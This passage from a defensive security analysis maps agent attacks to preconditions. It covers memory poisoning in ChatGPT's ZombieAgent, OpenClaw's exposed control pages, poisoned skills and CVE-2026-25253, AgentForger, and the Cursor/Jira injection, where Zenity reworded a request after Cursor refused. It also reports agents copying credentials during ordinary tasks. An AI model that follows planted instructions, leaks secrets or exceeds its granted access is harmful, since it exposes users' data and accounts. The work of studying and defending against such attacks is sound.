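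The researchers obtained that format beforehand by making the agent repeat its own prompt. The "single interaction" therefore doesn't include this reconnaissance, which an attacker could skip if the agent's code were public.

On MemoryOS, the agents retrieved the poisoned entry for 46.5% of relevant queries on average, and produced the attacker's output in 76.6% of those cases. The paper reports that both happened for 35.6% of relevant queries, compared with 18.1% on MemGPT, another memory system. The attacker's output was a fixed, insulting refusal to answer, so the tests did not show whether the attack could also make an agent misuse a tool.

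Retrieval became less reliable over time. The agents found the entry for 61.4% of first queries on the topic, but for only 35.4% of the first 50 queries. When the entry was an ordinary paragraph about the topic with a similar string attached, the rate fell from 58.1% to 8.8%. After the injection, the researchers added only conversations about other topics. Many genuine new entries on the same topic would probably have reduced retrieval further, as they did in the patient-record test.

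Access to the model's weights mattered a great deal. A string tuned on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model still worked on a fine-tuned copy, but never on the 3- or 14-billion-parameter versions. Tuning it on two sizes together raised the success rates on those versions to 36.8% and 64.2% when the entry was retrieved. Using a closed model better protects an operator against this particular string, but it doesn't change the agent's capabilities, so R should not mention the weights.

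Some attacks can also work when the agent does not store text in its original wording. Tian and colleagues leave systems that heavily rewrite their memories to future work, but *MemPoison* (2026) presents an attack designed to survive selective extraction and rewriting. *Transferable End-to-End Optimization for Indirect Long-Term Memory Poisoning in LLM Agents* (2026) counts a write as successful if the meaning survives, whatever the wording. An analyst who cleared an agent because it stores only summaries would miss such attacks, as well as GhostWriter's false facts, which survive summarising well.

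### ZombieAgent: memory combined with email

Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes attacks that the security company demonstrated on ChatGPT in 2025, including one that combined memory with email access. The user shared a file containing hidden instructions, and ChatGPT stored two rules from it in memory. The first was to look up a particular email from the attacker whenever the user sent a message, and to follow the instructions in that email. The second was to save any sensitive information the user shared.

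OpenAI had anticipated part of this. Once ChatGPT had used a connector, such as the one for Gmail, it could not use memory in the same chat, so a malicious email could not write to memory directly. But ChatGPT could still read its memory first and use Gmail afterwards. A shared file did not count as a connector, so an attacker could use one to put the rules into memory.

OpenAI also prevented ChatGPT from opening an attacker's web addresses if they came from memory. The stored rule did not need to contain any addresses because the email supplied them. Radware used ChatGPT's ability to open those addresses as the outbound channel.

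The record for this attack is:

```
R = saves text from shared files to memory without anyone's review
    AND reads that memory in later chats
    AND reads the user's email in those chats
    AND has a channel the attacker can read

G = the attacker has private data from each later chat
```

Without memory, the malicious email could still cause a leak when the user asked about their mail, but the attack would not return with every message. The attack also needed email, because the stored rule told ChatGPT to look up the attacker's instructions there. The attacker could change those instructions later, presumably by sending another message with the same subject. Radware also caused a different harm using memory alone, by altering a user's stored medical history so that ChatGPT gave misleading medical advice.

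OpenAI's restriction failed because it covered only one order of events. A reviewer who recorded "cannot use memory and email together" would have wrongly cleared the product. The configuration should list "reads memory, then email" and "reads email, then writes memory" as separate abilities.

Radware reported the problems on 26 September 2025, and OpenAI fixed them on 16 December. SecurityWeek's *‘ZombieAgent’ Attack Let Researchers Take Over ChatGPT* gives the same account of the stored rules and the fix date, based on Radware's report. TechRadar's *This 'ZombieAgent' zero click vulnerability allows for silent account takeover* notes that Radware did not explain the fix, and nobody outside OpenAI appears to know what it changed. An analyst therefore cannot tell which line of R no longer holds, and should test the current product before removing any line.

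### Which condition each remedy removes

| Remedy | Condition it removes | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| No automatic writes | Writing, for text that nobody has approved | Entries the user approves by mistake; poisoned retrieval stores |
| Separate stores per user | Writing, when the attacker is another user | Attacks through the victim's own email and files |
| Source labels | None alone; with a rule attached, any of the three | Attacks from a source the rule trusts |
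| Expiry | Retrieval, after the expiry date | Attacks before that date; newer copies of the entry |

Turning off automatic writes is the most direct remedy, but it has to cover both memory that the model writes and memory that separate software writes. In the ZombieAgent attack, the model decided to save the rules. When separate software does the saving, blocking the model's writes has no effect. Either the user must approve each entry, or the system must save only what the user has typed. Approval is weaker, because an entry such as "Mallory has joined the records team" looks sensible to save.

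Separate stores would stop the shared-memory version of MINJA, because the attacker's queries would never reach a colleague's memory. They do nothing against GhostWriter, in which the victim's own agent writes the entry. The hospital's staff would also lose the benefit of one another's queries, which was their reason for sharing a memory.

A source label records where an entry came from. Software then needs a rule that uses the label, such as never saving text from outside the company, or removing an agent's sending tool once the agent retrieves such an entry. The memory also needs a place to store the label, which an undifferentiated memory like OpenClaw's lacks. *A Survey of Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) lists similar controls on the origin of documents in retrieval stores, along with rules on who may retrieve which document.

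Ordinary software should assign the trust label based on the channel the text arrived through. If a language model judges trustworthiness instead, an attacker can influence the judgement. Sunil and colleagues tested a defence that gave each candidate memory a trust score. With Gemini-2.0-Flash, it accepted 82 entries, all with perfect scores, and 54 of them were malicious. With GPT-4o-mini, it rejected all 23 candidates, including harmless ones, which left the agent with no memory.

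Torres and colleagues had better results with a checklist that includes the source. It let an average of 15% of the malicious entries into memory on the three models other than Llama, and 77% on Llama. Adding a second check at retrieval reduced overall attack success to below 12%, or 20% with Llama, and made the agents only slightly less useful. The attackers in these tests did not know about the defence or adapt to it. The checks make attacks less likely to succeed but do not remove a precondition for them.

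Expiry limits how long a stored entry remains available for a matching request to retrieve. Sunil and colleagues built a version that gradually lowers the trust scores of older entries, but their tests provide no evidence that it works. One run stored nothing that could expire, and in the other, all the malicious entries kept scores high enough to pass.

An agent can also renew a poisoned entry by accident. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) placed malicious text in a single tool result and followed it through later sessions on five memory systems, all of which proved susceptible. The paper distinguishes persistence, when the agent retrieves the original entry, from propagation, when later writes copy the text into new entries or add it to harmless ones. Suppose entries expire after 30 days, and on day 29 the agent acts on a false address from memory and logs what it did.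 The original entry disappears the next day, but the log entry with the same address lasts another month. Every derived entry therefore has to inherit the date of its original source and expire based on that date.

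## Attacks through management and configuration interfaces

Controls on what an agent saves or retrieves don't protect it from an attacker who can open its management interface. The memory and retrieval attacks required the agent to read something an outsider had written, such as an email or a shared file. An attacker with access to the management interface can instead enter instructions where the user normally does, or copy the agent's credentials.

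Reviews that start from untrusted content can therefore miss these attacks. Suppose an agent reads mail only from trusted colleagues, so its operator concludes that it lacks property A in Meta's Rule of Two, which is processing untrustworthy inputs. The operator then gives it private files and a command line. If a stranger can open the agent's chat page, the agent has all three properties, because the stranger's messages are untrustworthy inputs. The rule covers this case, but a reviewer checking inboxes and web tools can easily overlook a page that only the owner is supposed to use.

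The model's resistance to prompt injection also helps less here. An injected email works only if the model treats data as an instruction, but an attacker using the owner's chat box can type instructions directly, and the model usually can't distinguish them from the owner's.

### The open OpenClaw control pages

OpenClaw, called Clawdbot and Moltbot until late January 2026, is an open-source agent that people run on their own machines and connect to their messaging apps, email and calendars. On 9 February, MITRE (2026) published an investigation of four attacks that researchers had carried out on it. Sundar (2026) explains in *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* that the team wanted to find the techniques attackers rely on most.

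In the case dated 25 January, a researcher searched Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices, for the title of OpenClaw's control page and found hundreds of these pages on the public internet. Some had authentication switched on, but according to MITRE's step-by-step record, a misconfigured proxy (software that relays web requests) let the researcher in anyway.

The control page displayed the agent's configuration file, which held credentials in plain text. Across the exposed instances, the researcher found kels for Anthropic's models, Telegram and Slack credentials, and links for adding a device to a Signal account. An attacker could copy these without using the model. The researcher also used the page's chat box to make the agent print its system prompt and run commands.

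| What the attacker could get | What made it possible | Possible if the agent had no command line? |
|---|---|---|
| Credentials for connected services | The page displayed the configuration file | Yes |
| The agent's system prompt | The chat box, and a tool that could read the file | Probably, because the model already has the prompt in its context |
| More secrets, from the agent's running environment | The chat box and the command-line tool | No |
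| Full control of the agent's container | The chat box and a command-line tool running as root, the all-powerful account | No |
| Private message histories, and messages sent in the user's name | Stolen credentials for messaging apps | Yes |

MITRE lists the last row as a step the researcher could have taken, not one that happened. The step matters when responding to an attack because an attacker can use stolen messaging credentials from another machine. Removing the command line would not have protected the credentials, and they would keep working even after the agent was shut down, until the owner revoked them.

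Exposure and the agent's tools therefore need separate records. The first covers the credentials:

```
R = has a management interface that outsiders can open
    AND that interface displays stored credentials

G = the attacker has those credentials
```

The second covers the chat box:

```
R = has a management interface that outsiders can open
    AND that interface accepts prompts

G = reads text that outsiders can write
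    AND shows its answers to outsiders
```

The second record's gains connect it to the earlier patterns. If the agent has a command line, the search adds command execution in the next round. If the agent has private data, the attacker can ask for it and read the reply on the page. "Shows its answers to outsiders" should therefore be added to the outbound channels in the data-theft record, since an agent with no email or browsing tool can still leak data this way.

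Copying technique identifiers from the case would obscure this difference. MITRE's description says the researcher prompted the agent directly, but MITRE tags the researcher's chat messages with the identifier for indirect prompt injection, which it also uses for the malicious web page in its fourth case. An analyst who relied only on the identifier might conclude that an agent that reads no outside content is not vulnerable to this attack.

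### How many control pages were exposed

Censys' *OpenClaw in the Wild*, based on the company's own internet scans, reports 21,639 exposed instances on 31 January 2026, up from about 1,000 less than a week earlier. Censys counted pages whose title matched one of the agent's two former names. Most still required a token before a visitor could see or use anything.

Vectra AI's *From Clawdbot to OpenClaw* points out that "exposed" can mean that a page is reachable from the internet, that a scanner can recognise it even though it requires a login, or that a stranger can use it without valid credentials. Censys counted recognisable pages. Only a page that strangers can use meets the preconditions in the two records above, so the figure is not a count of agents that anyone could take over. Requiring a token does not guarantee safety either, given the misconfigured proxy.

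Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* reports a larger count by the security company SecurityScorecard, which found 40,214 instances at 28,663 internet addresses and considered 63% of deployments vulnerable. The article links only 1,493 instances, under 4%, to known vulnerabilities. The 63% seems to rest on a much broader test, and it doesn't show what share of deployments is open to strangers.

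The sources also disagree about why so many pages were public. Censys writes that OpenClaw by default accepts connections only from the computer it runs on, and that its documentation recommends an encrypted tunnel for remote use. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported on 9 February that the control interface accepts connections from every network by default. Since both descriptions can't be true of the same installation, operators should check which addresses their own copy listens on, then test from outside whether the page opens and what it shows without a login.

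### Three other ways into OpenClaw

In the second case, dated 26 January, a researcher published a poisoned skill on ClawdHub, a public registry. A skill is a package of instructions that teaches an agent a new task. The researcher used a script to inflate the skill's download count past 4,000 within an hour. This made the skill look popular, but the count is weak evidence of how many people installed it. ClawdHub did not display all of a skill's files, so users could not easily inspect the malicious one before downloading.

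MITRE calls this an OpenClaw case, but the run in its record took place in Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. When the user made a request that matched the skill, the agent read the hidden instructions and asked permission to run a command that contacted the researcher's server. The server's address resembled ClawdHub's, and the user agreed. The command only contacted the server and warned the user. An attack of this kind requires an agent that can run commands and loads skills that outsiders can write, but the agent doesn't have to be OpenClaw.

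The third case is a flaw in OpenClaw itself, CVE-2026-25253. depthfirst's *1-Click RCE To Steal Your OpenClaw Data and Keys (CVE-2026-25253)* (2026), published on 1 February, describes how the company's automated code audit found one vulnerability, which a researcher then combined with another. The attack targeted the gateway, the program that carries messages and settings from the control page to the agent. The browser stores the token it needs to use the gateway.

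OpenClaw's control page accepted a gateway address from the link that opened it. The Hacker News (2026) quotes an advisory by OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, saying that the page connected to this address automatically, without checking it, and sent the stored token. Clicking an attacker's link therefore sent the token to the attacker. A script on the attacker's site then used the victim's browser to connect to the real gateway and logged in with the token. The attacker could then change the agent's settings, including its protections, and run commands on the victim's computer.

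GitLab's *CVE-2026-25253* (2026) states that the attack worked even when the gateway accepted connections only from the victim's own computer, because the victim's browser made the outgoing connection. Users who had followed the documentation and kept the interface local were still vulnerable, and a scan like Censys's would not have found their gateways.

The model also had no part in the theft of the token. MITRE's summary table blurs this by describing malicious links as taking effect when the agent opens them, whereas its step record has the script running in the user's browser. An analyst working from the table would add web browsing to the requirement and wrongly clear agents without it. The record should be:

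```
R = runs an OpenClaw version before 2026.1.29
    AND the user's browser holds the gateway's token
    AND that browser can reach the gateway

G = outsiders can use the gateway as its owner
```

NIST's *CVE-2026-25253 Detail* (2026) gives the same version boundary. OpenClaw released the corrected version on 30 January, before depthfirst published its post. Updating removes a condition this attack requires.

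The fourth case, from the security company HiddenLayer and dated 3 February, again used indirect prompt injection. A user asked OpenClaw to summarise a web page that looked like part of the OpenClaw project. Text on the page imitated the markers that separate user messages from tool results, and the agent downloaded and ran a script. The script added instructions to a file that OpenClaw includes in its system prompt. Whenever the user later greeted the agent, it fetched new tasks from the researchers' server and carried them out.

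| Case | Attacker's way in | What the agent or its software had to allow | User's part | Did the control page have to be public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open control pages | The control page | Displaying credentials; for commands, a command-line tool | None | Yes |
| Poisoned skill | A public registry | Loading the skill's text; running commands | Installing the skill, making a matching request and confirming the command | No |
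| One-click flaw | A link | Sending the token to an unchecked address; control through the gateway | Clicking the link | No |
| Malicious web page | A web page | Fetching pages; running commands; changing an instruction file | Asking for a summary, then greeting the agent | No |

A filter on what the agent reads might have stopped the poisoned skill or the malicious page, but it would have had no effect on the token theft or on credentials displayed in a public control page. MITRE's report listed the mitigations for attacks that modify an agent's configuration as "Still Under Investigation".

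### AgentForger

The OpenClaw attacks took over existing agents, but Zenity Labs, a security company, demonstrated an attack on ChatGPT that created a new agent. It targeted OpenAI's Workspace Agents, which employees create by describing what they want in a chat with a builder. These agents can use services such as Outlook, Slack and Google Drive, and can run on a schedule.

A link that opened the builder could contain instructions, which the builder submitted automatically. Zenity put instructions in such a link. When the victim clicked it, the builder created an agent, attached services the victim had already connected, changed the agent's approval settings and published it. The builder also ran the agent in preview mode, which acts on the real accounts. Twelve hourly schedules, staggered five minutes apart, then kept the agent running without another click.

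Zenity gives three prerequisites:

- the victim was logged in to ChatGPT;
- the victim had access to Workspace Agents;
- the victim had authorised at least one connector, the link between ChatGPT and an outside service.

The connector had to exist already because a new connection would have shown the victim a consent screen. The victim also had to click the link, and the builder had to let the submitted text change settings that normally protect the user. These conditions are missing from the list, perhaps because Zenity describes them as the attack itself and its root causes, but a record needs them:

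```
R = has a builder that acts on text in a link without confirmation
    AND that builder can publish agents and change their permissions
    AND new agents can use services the user has already connected

G = the attacker has an agent that acts with the user's access
```

One connector satisfies R, but the harm depends on which connector it is. Zenity's agent checked the victim's Outlook inbox for emails with new tasks and emailed the results back. With only a file-storage connector, the attacker would have needed another way to send tasks and collect the results. An attacker therefore needs at least one authorised connector to forge an agent with some access to the victim's services, but the theft that Zenity demonstrated also required email.

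Zenity Labs showed in its own tests that an attacker could gain a lot when the agent was connected to several services. In reply to one email, the agent returned a map of the organisation's people, roles and projects. It found a list of employees with their pay and a board presentation that mentioned planned job cuts. It also searched Slack for passwords and emailed what it found to the attacker. In other tests, it used the victim's Teams account to send colleagues a link to a fake login page, and it prepared a request to approve a payment of $242,500.

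Zenity argues that AgentForger meets all three conditions of the lethal trifecta, with the link as the untrusted content. That is right for the agent after the click, but the agent did not exist before then, so an inventory of the company's existing agents would not have revealed the problem. The capability belonged to the employee's account, which could create an agent and give it access. Where employees can build agents, the inventory needs a separate entry for the agent builder, listing the services it can attach and the settings it can change.

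Zenity reported the flaw on 4 June 2026, and OpenAI fixed it on 8 June. According to The Decoder's *One tampered ChatGPT link could spawn a rogue AI agent*, OpenAI removed the link parameter that carried the instructions. This removes the first line of R and stops this attack. Neither account reports whether the builder can still change an agent's permissions in response to a single prompt. The second line should therefore still be tested, because it determines how much damage an outsider's text can do if it reaches the builder by another route.

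### Write access to settings is a capability

An agent that can edit its own files can gain new abilities without a builder adding them. In *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026) examined OpenClaw and three similar agents, and noted that agents of this kind can extend themselves by installing skills written by others or by modifying their own code. An analyst who lists only the tools present at the time of review may miss abilities the agent can add later.

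The effect of write access depends on which file the agent can change. Pirch and colleagues point out that instruction files guide the model but don't enforce anything or provide new abilities. A changed instruction file can make an agent misuse its email tool, but it can't supply an email tool. A changed configuration file can give the agent new abilities if the file determines which tools the software loads, where commands run or which actions need a person's approval. The coding agent Amp could write to a configuration file of this kind.

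In the notation used here, write access to configuration implies every capability the configuration can switch on. If an agent can edit a file that enables a command line, the analyst should add "runs commands" to the agent's list of capabilities before searching for matching patterns. The list should include only capabilities that would work in that deployment. For example, enabling an email tool is of little use if the agent has no mail account and can't obtain one.

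An agent with a command line can usually change any file that its user account can change, even if nobody gave it a tool for editing settings. HiddenLayer's script altered the instruction file this way. Pirch and colleagues found a related weakness in all four agents. The software enforced limits on file access at the same privilege level at which it processed input, so an attacker who gains control of that process may be able to bypass the limits too. A setting counts as fixed only if something outside the agent's control enforces it, such as a separate user account.

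### Protecting the files from the agent

Chen, Denis and colleagues (2026), in *Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents*, studied attacks on the files that shape an agent's later behaviour, which they call its self-state. Their analysis assumes, as R does, that the attacker already controls the model. They then ask whether the operating system can protect the files from the agent's own legitimate write access. They sort the targets into three classes:

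| Target | What it contains | Example of a harmful change |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | Facts kept across tasks, session logs, notes on a topic | A false address for a colleague |
| Instructions | The agent's identity, assumptions about the user, rules of behaviour, guidance on using tools | An order to fetch tasks from an attacker's server |
| Configuration | Runtime settings and schedules for automatic actions | A new task that runs every five minutes |

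A file's class depends on what it does, not on its name. MITRE calls the file in the HiddenLayer case a configuration file, but its contents go into the system prompt, so it also works as instructions. A reviewer who checked only files labelled "config" could miss this file.

Chen and colleagues also classify attacks by the operation (changing, adding or deleting content, or making the file unreadable), the size of the change and its timing. Their main matrix combines targets, operations and sizes into 23 types of attack. The smallest changes affect four bytes or fewer, which is enough to switch a setting from false to true. Making a file unreadable can be just as harmful, because some software skips files it can't load. If the file contained a safety rule, the agent runs without it.

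The first experiment tested ways to protect a memory file in a simplified version of OpenClaw on Linux. Marking the file read-only blocked direct edits, but the agent could still delete or replace the file because it could write to the folder. Transferring ownership of the file to the administrator's account did not prevent either. An "immutable" flag and two access-control systems, AppArmor and Landlock, blocked all six operations tested, but they also blocked an update that the operator had approved.

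That drawback is serious for memory, which an agent has to update as it works. It should be much smaller for a configuration file that only a person needs to change, so the stronger mechanisms look more practical there. With one in place, an analyst can drop "writes its own configuration" from the list of capabilities, but only after testing whether the agent can edit, replace or delete the file, rather than relying on a read-only label.

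Detection worked less well. The researchers compared several monitoring tools on 55 attacks and 60 normal runs. AIDE, which checks whether files have changed, caught 52 attacks but raised an alarm in 32 normal runs, which were all the normal runs where the agent had legitimately updated its own files. STIDE, which looks for unfamiliar sequences of system calls, caught all 55 attacks but flagged 58 of the 60 normal runs. The most selective methods flagged only three normal runs, but they could assess just 23 of the attacks and caught at most 15. The operating system could reliably identify which process had changed which file, but not whether the user would have wanted the change.

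Backups helped when the agent could not reach them. In one set of tests, copies kept under a separate account restored the files after all eight attacks, but copies under the agent's own account were lost when the attack also deleted backups. Restoring a backup also discards any legitimate changes made since, and someone has to work out which copy predates the attack.

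## Matching attack patterns to a deployed agent

To match attack patterns to an agent, an analyst needs a list of everything the agent can do, including any ability to change its own configuration. An operator who lists only the connectors they remember installing will miss the tools that came with the agent, the permissions behind each connector and any page that strangers can open.

### The capability inventory

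| Part of the configuration | What to record |
|---|---|
| Connected tools | Every operation each connector offers, and what its credential permits |
| Built-in tools | File access, web requests, a command line and anything else that came with the agent |
| Entry points | Each source the agent reads, and which outsiders can write to it |
| Outbound channels | Each place the agent can send or display data, and who can read it there |
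| Memory and retrieval stores | Who or what writes to each store, and which agents and users read it |
| Management interfaces | Each page, port or API, the addresses it listens on, and what it allows without a login |
| Approvals | Which actions wait for a person, what that person sees, and who can change the setting |

What an agent can do often depends more on its credential than on its connector. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) gives the example of a classic GitHub access token with the broad "repo" permission. An agent with this token can use about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository its user can access. The inventory must list all of these repositories, even though the user may have wanted help with only one project.

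*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes five levels at which an operator can limit privilege: which tools the agent sees, whether the current step needs the tool, which values the agent may pass to it, how much data the tool returns, and how much authority a sub-agent receives. An inventory that covers only the first level would not show the difference between an email tool restricted to one recipient and one that can write to anybody.

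The inventory should include tools that nobody expects the agent to use. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026) tested eleven models on tasks that a less powerful tool could have handled. Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 chose an unnecessarily powerful tool less than 10% of the time, but most of the others did so more often, especially after a tool had failed.

A tool's description is weak evidence of what the tool does. MCP lets suppliers attach four hints to a tool: whether it only reads, whether its changes are destructive, whether repeating a call is safe, and whether it interacts with outside entities. The cautious default is to treat a tool without hints as able to make destructive changes and interact with outside entities. But a supplier can set the hints wrongly, and according to the project's blog (Model Context Protocol, 2026), developers should not trust them unless they trust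 the server. *Description-Code Inconsistency in Real-world MCP Servers* (2026) found mismatches between descriptions and code, some involving unsafe behaviour, and notes that either outdated documentation or malice can cause them.

*Parasites in the Toolchain* (Zhao, Hou and colleagues, 2025) examined 12,230 tools from 1,360 MCP servers for three abilities: bringing in outside text, reading private data and sending data out. The tools' descriptions suggested that 5,666 had at least one of these abilities, but the researchers confirmed only 1,062 by running them. The other 4,604 are not necessarily harmless, because about 30% of the servers needed access tokens the team could not get, and some servers did not run reliably. An operator already has the tokens for its own agent and can test it with harmless planted data. The inventory should state which entries have been tested and which rely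 only on a description.

Connectors can also include management interfaces. Pluto Security's *MCPwnfluence* describes mcp-atlassian, a popular MCP server with more than 40 tools for the ticket system Jira and the document system Confluence. The server also opened a port on the developer's machine that required no authentication, so anyone on the same network could write files anywhere on that machine. A list of the connector's tools would not have revealed this. Access controls on remote servers need checking too. *Exposed by Design* (2026) cites a scan of 7,973 MCP servers on the public internet, most of which lacked OAuth, a common standard for controlling access.

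The analyst then adds implied capabilities. Zhao and colleagues found two tools that had all three capabilities they were looking for. One of them ran commands, so an agent could use it to fetch a web page, read a local settings file and upload the contents. A command line's capabilities depend on the deployment, however. For example, it can't upload anything from a container with no network access.

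### Toxic flow analysis

Software can do part of the matching. Invariant Labs (2025), the research division of the security company Snyk, announced one such method, toxic flow analysis. A toxic flow is a sequence of tool calls that an attacker can use to do harm, even if each tool is harmless alone. The agent may combine its tools in any way, and 40 tools have more than a trillion possible combinations.

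Labels make this manageable. Invariant Labs' *Issue Code Reference* defines four, and one tool may have several:

- **untrusted content:** the tool's output may contain an attacker's text;
- **private data:** the tool shows private data to the agent;
- **public sink:** the tool can send information to the attacker or make it public;
- **destructive:** the tool can do irreversible damage, such as deleting a file or sending money.

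Snyk Labs' *Unmasking the Toxic Flow Analysis* (2025) explains that the software first builds a flow graph, which maps the orders in which the agent might call its tools and attaches the labels. It then identifies and scores the dangerous sequences. The published codes cover two combinations. Untrusted content, private data and a public sink make a "data leak" flow, while untrusted content and a destructive tool make a "destructive" flow.

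If nothing restricts the order of calls, a data leak flow exists whenever the agent's tools together have all three labels, so there is no need to search every combination. The graph is useful when something restricts the order, such as a rule that the agent can't write to memory after reading email. The method can also use records of the agent's actual runs, which show the sequences that have occurred so far.

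Neither combination includes memory, and both can miss a false payment request sent to colleagues. The request involves no private data, so it is not a data leak flow, and a reviewer might not consider an email tool destructive.

Invariant Labs released the method in a scanner called MCP-scan. Its successor, Snyk's *Agent Scan*, searches a computer's configuration files for agents, MCP servers and skills, then connects to the servers and collects their tool descriptions. To connect to local servers, it has to start them by running whatever commands the files contain, so operators should scan untrusted configurations in a sandbox. *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills* (2026) quotes a caveat from the scanner's documentation: "no findings does not mean no risk."

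There is little independent evidence on how well software can judge an agent from its configuration. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a related task, finding capabilities that an agent did not need. Its results are given as F1 scores, which run from 0 to 1 and penalise both misses and false alarms. Across 1,187 configurations, a scanner that combined five rules scored 0.654, barely better than the 0.601 for flagging every capability. On the configurations that both judged, a language model scored 0.695 and the scanner scored 0.648. In one of the six data sources, a rule that looked only at the order of the entries found all 510 unneeded capabilities without an error, because that source always listed the needed capability first. A buyer should therefore ask how a scanner's maker built the test set.

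In *Toxic flow analysis for AI* (2025), the consultancy Thoughtworks called the method early-stage and placed it in its "Assess" category. Thoughtworks kept it there in April 2026, while describing it as a primary technique for finding unsafe data paths.

### The Cursor and Jira case

MCP-scan originally examined only the MCP servers a user had installed. In August 2025, Zenity Labs' *AgentFlayer* showed that this was not enough by describing how a Jira ticket could make the code editor Cursor leak a developer's secrets. Many companies copy customer requests from a support platform such as Zendesk into Jira, so anyone who knew the support address could create a ticket by email. The attack began when a developer asked Cursor for help with that ticket.

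Cursor refused the first version, which asked openly for API keys. Zenity then described the secrets indirectly, and Cursor found an access token in the code repository. Cursor could send the token in a web request to the attacker's site or in a ticket comment, which the support platform might copy back to the customer.

A second test targeted cloud credentials stored outside the repository. Zenity had turned on the External-File Protection setting, but Cursor still read the files. Zenity's account is inconsistent about whether Cursor could act without approval in this test. Zenity does report that Cursor had the request ready and would have sent the credentials automatically in auto-run mode, which removes the approval step.

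Snyk Labs' *What is the “Cursor + Jira MCP 0-Click” vulnerability?* (2025) applies Snyk's labels to the attack. The Jira tool supplied untrusted content, Cursor's access to local files supplied private data, and Cursor's web requests were the public sink. Only the Jira tool came from a server that the user had installed. Snyk acknowledged that its scanner would have missed the attack and added Cursor's built-in tools to the scan.

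The Jira connection can be dangerous even without those tools. Cato Networks (2025) describes an attack in which an outsider files a support ticket containing planted instructions and an employee asks an AI tool to process it. The tool follows the instructions with the employee's permissions and writes internal data into the ticket, where the outsider can read it. The ticket system supplies the entry point, the private data and the outbound channel, which an inventory with a single line for "Jira" would not show.

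Zenity reported the problem to Cursor on 27 June 2025. Cursor replied that the problem was known and recommended connecting only servers that access trusted content. A Jira server might have looked trustworthy to a developer who did not know that customers' emails became tickets. Zenity therefore advises companies to trace each connected data source and check whether any of its content comes from outside the company.

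### Labels that a gateway enforces

SAMOS, developed at Brown University, uses similar labels to block tool calls while the agent runs, whereas a scanner only warns the operator. The master's thesis *Securing MCP-based Agent Workflows* (Ntousakis, 2026) gives each tool two confidentiality labels, one for what it reads and one for where it writes. Each label is high or low. For example, a tool that reads private repositories has a high read label, and one that writes to public repositories has a low write label.

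Up to five more annotations indicate whether a tool needs the network, the file system, environment variables (settings that often contain keys), other programs or software libraries. An annotation can name particular web domains or folders. Operators can also use these annotations to restrict the tool's container. For example, a tool that adds numbers and is annotated as needing no network would get no network access.

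SAMOS routes every tool call through a gateway that tracks the session's confidentiality level. Ntousakis applied this to the GitHub exploit. When the agent reads an issue from a public repository, the gateway marks the session as low confidentiality. If text planted in the issue then makes the agent try to open a private repository, the gateway blocks the call. The attack needs the agent to read outsiders' text and private repositories in the same session, and SAMOS removes that condition. The thesis covers only this order. An operator should also test the case where the agent opens the private repository first, because private data would already be in the model's context when the planted issue arrived.

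In the GitHub case, the file-reading tool can open both public and private repositories, so neither label fits it. This problem affects any inventory. Ntousakis suggests either changing the tool to report the confidentiality of what it returns or splitting it in two. People have to write the labels by hand, and two levels cannot distinguish different kinds of private data. The thesis tests SAMOS on one case and does not measure how often it would block legitimate work.

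Willison (2025), in *MCP Colors*, describes a simpler scheme from Tim Kellogg. A tool is red if it exposes the agent to untrusted instructions, and blue if it can take a critical action that an attacker should not be able to trigger. The agent avoids mixing the two colours. This scheme would catch the false payment request if someone had coloured the email tool blue.

### Private data that moves during ordinary work

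Labels can also go out of date without an attack. *MCPHunt* (Li, Sun et al., 2026) measured how often agents copied credentials across a boundary, such as from a database into a file, when there was no attacker. Each agent had eight MCP servers, including ones for files, a database, a browser and a shell. The researchers planted fake credentials in the data, gave the agents ordinary tasks and searched their later write requests for the planted strings. They recorded 3,615 runs across five models and 147 tasks.

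Some tasks told the agent to copy everything, so a credential in the copy was expected. The researchers counted these separately from tasks that asked only for output such as a summary or a script, where the agent could have left the credentials out. In the second group, the rate ranged from 11.5% for GPT-5.2 to 41.3% for MiniMax-M2.7.

Whether GPT-5.4 copied credentials depended heavily on how it encountered them. Across both kinds of task, it copied them in 29 of 39 runs that took data from a web page, but in none of the 39 where it came across secrets incidentally. Detailed instructions about what to remove cut GPT-5.4's rate on the second group from 13.9% to 0.3%, but helped much less with the other two models tested.

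These are not attack success rates, and a copied credential had not necessarily reached an outsider. They matter for matching because each copy can put private data in an ordinary location. If an agent copies an access key from an administrator's page into a shared report, a second agent that reads only shared reports can now see the key, although nobody has changed its tools. The inventory should therefore record where each agent saves its output, and list that location as private if any of the agent's sources are private.

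The true rates may be higher, because the search missed credentials that an agent had encoded or paraphrased. The researchers wrote the tasks themselves and did not test email or cloud storage.

### Two agents and five patterns

An invented example shows how matching works. It uses seven capabilities:

- **u:** reads untrusted text
- **d:** reads private data
- **m:** sends messages that outsiders can read
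- **w:** writes to memory
- **r:** reads that memory later
- **x:** runs shell commands
- **g:** has a management page open to strangers

A support agent that answers customers' tickets has u, d, m, w and r. A coding agent reads public bug reports and runs commands, so its operator has listed u and x. But it works on a developer's laptop with private files and an internet connection, so x also gives it d and m.

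| Pattern | Requirement | Support agent (u, d, m, w, r) | Coding agent as listed (u, x) | Coding agent with implied capabilities (u, x, d, m) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1: theft | u AND d AND m | **Match** | No: lacks d, m | **Match** |
| P2: delayed theft through memory | u AND w AND r AND d AND m | **Match** | No: lacks w, r, d, m | No: lacks w, r |
| P3: command execution | u AND x | No: lacks x | **Match** | **Match** |
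| P4: takeover | g | No: lacks g | No: lacks g | No: lacks g |
| P5: unwanted messages | u AND m | **Match** | No: lacks m | **Match** |

The operator's list for the coding agent has no email tool and no private data source, so a reviewer who skipped the implied capabilities would have wrongly concluded that the agent couldn't be used to steal data. The third column for the agents depends on the laptop. If the agent loaded notes from a file at the start of each session, it could edit that file through the shell. It would then also have w and r, and P2 would match.

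The missing letters show how close an agent is to matching another pattern. Giving the support agent a code interpreter that can run shell commands would add P3 to its matches.

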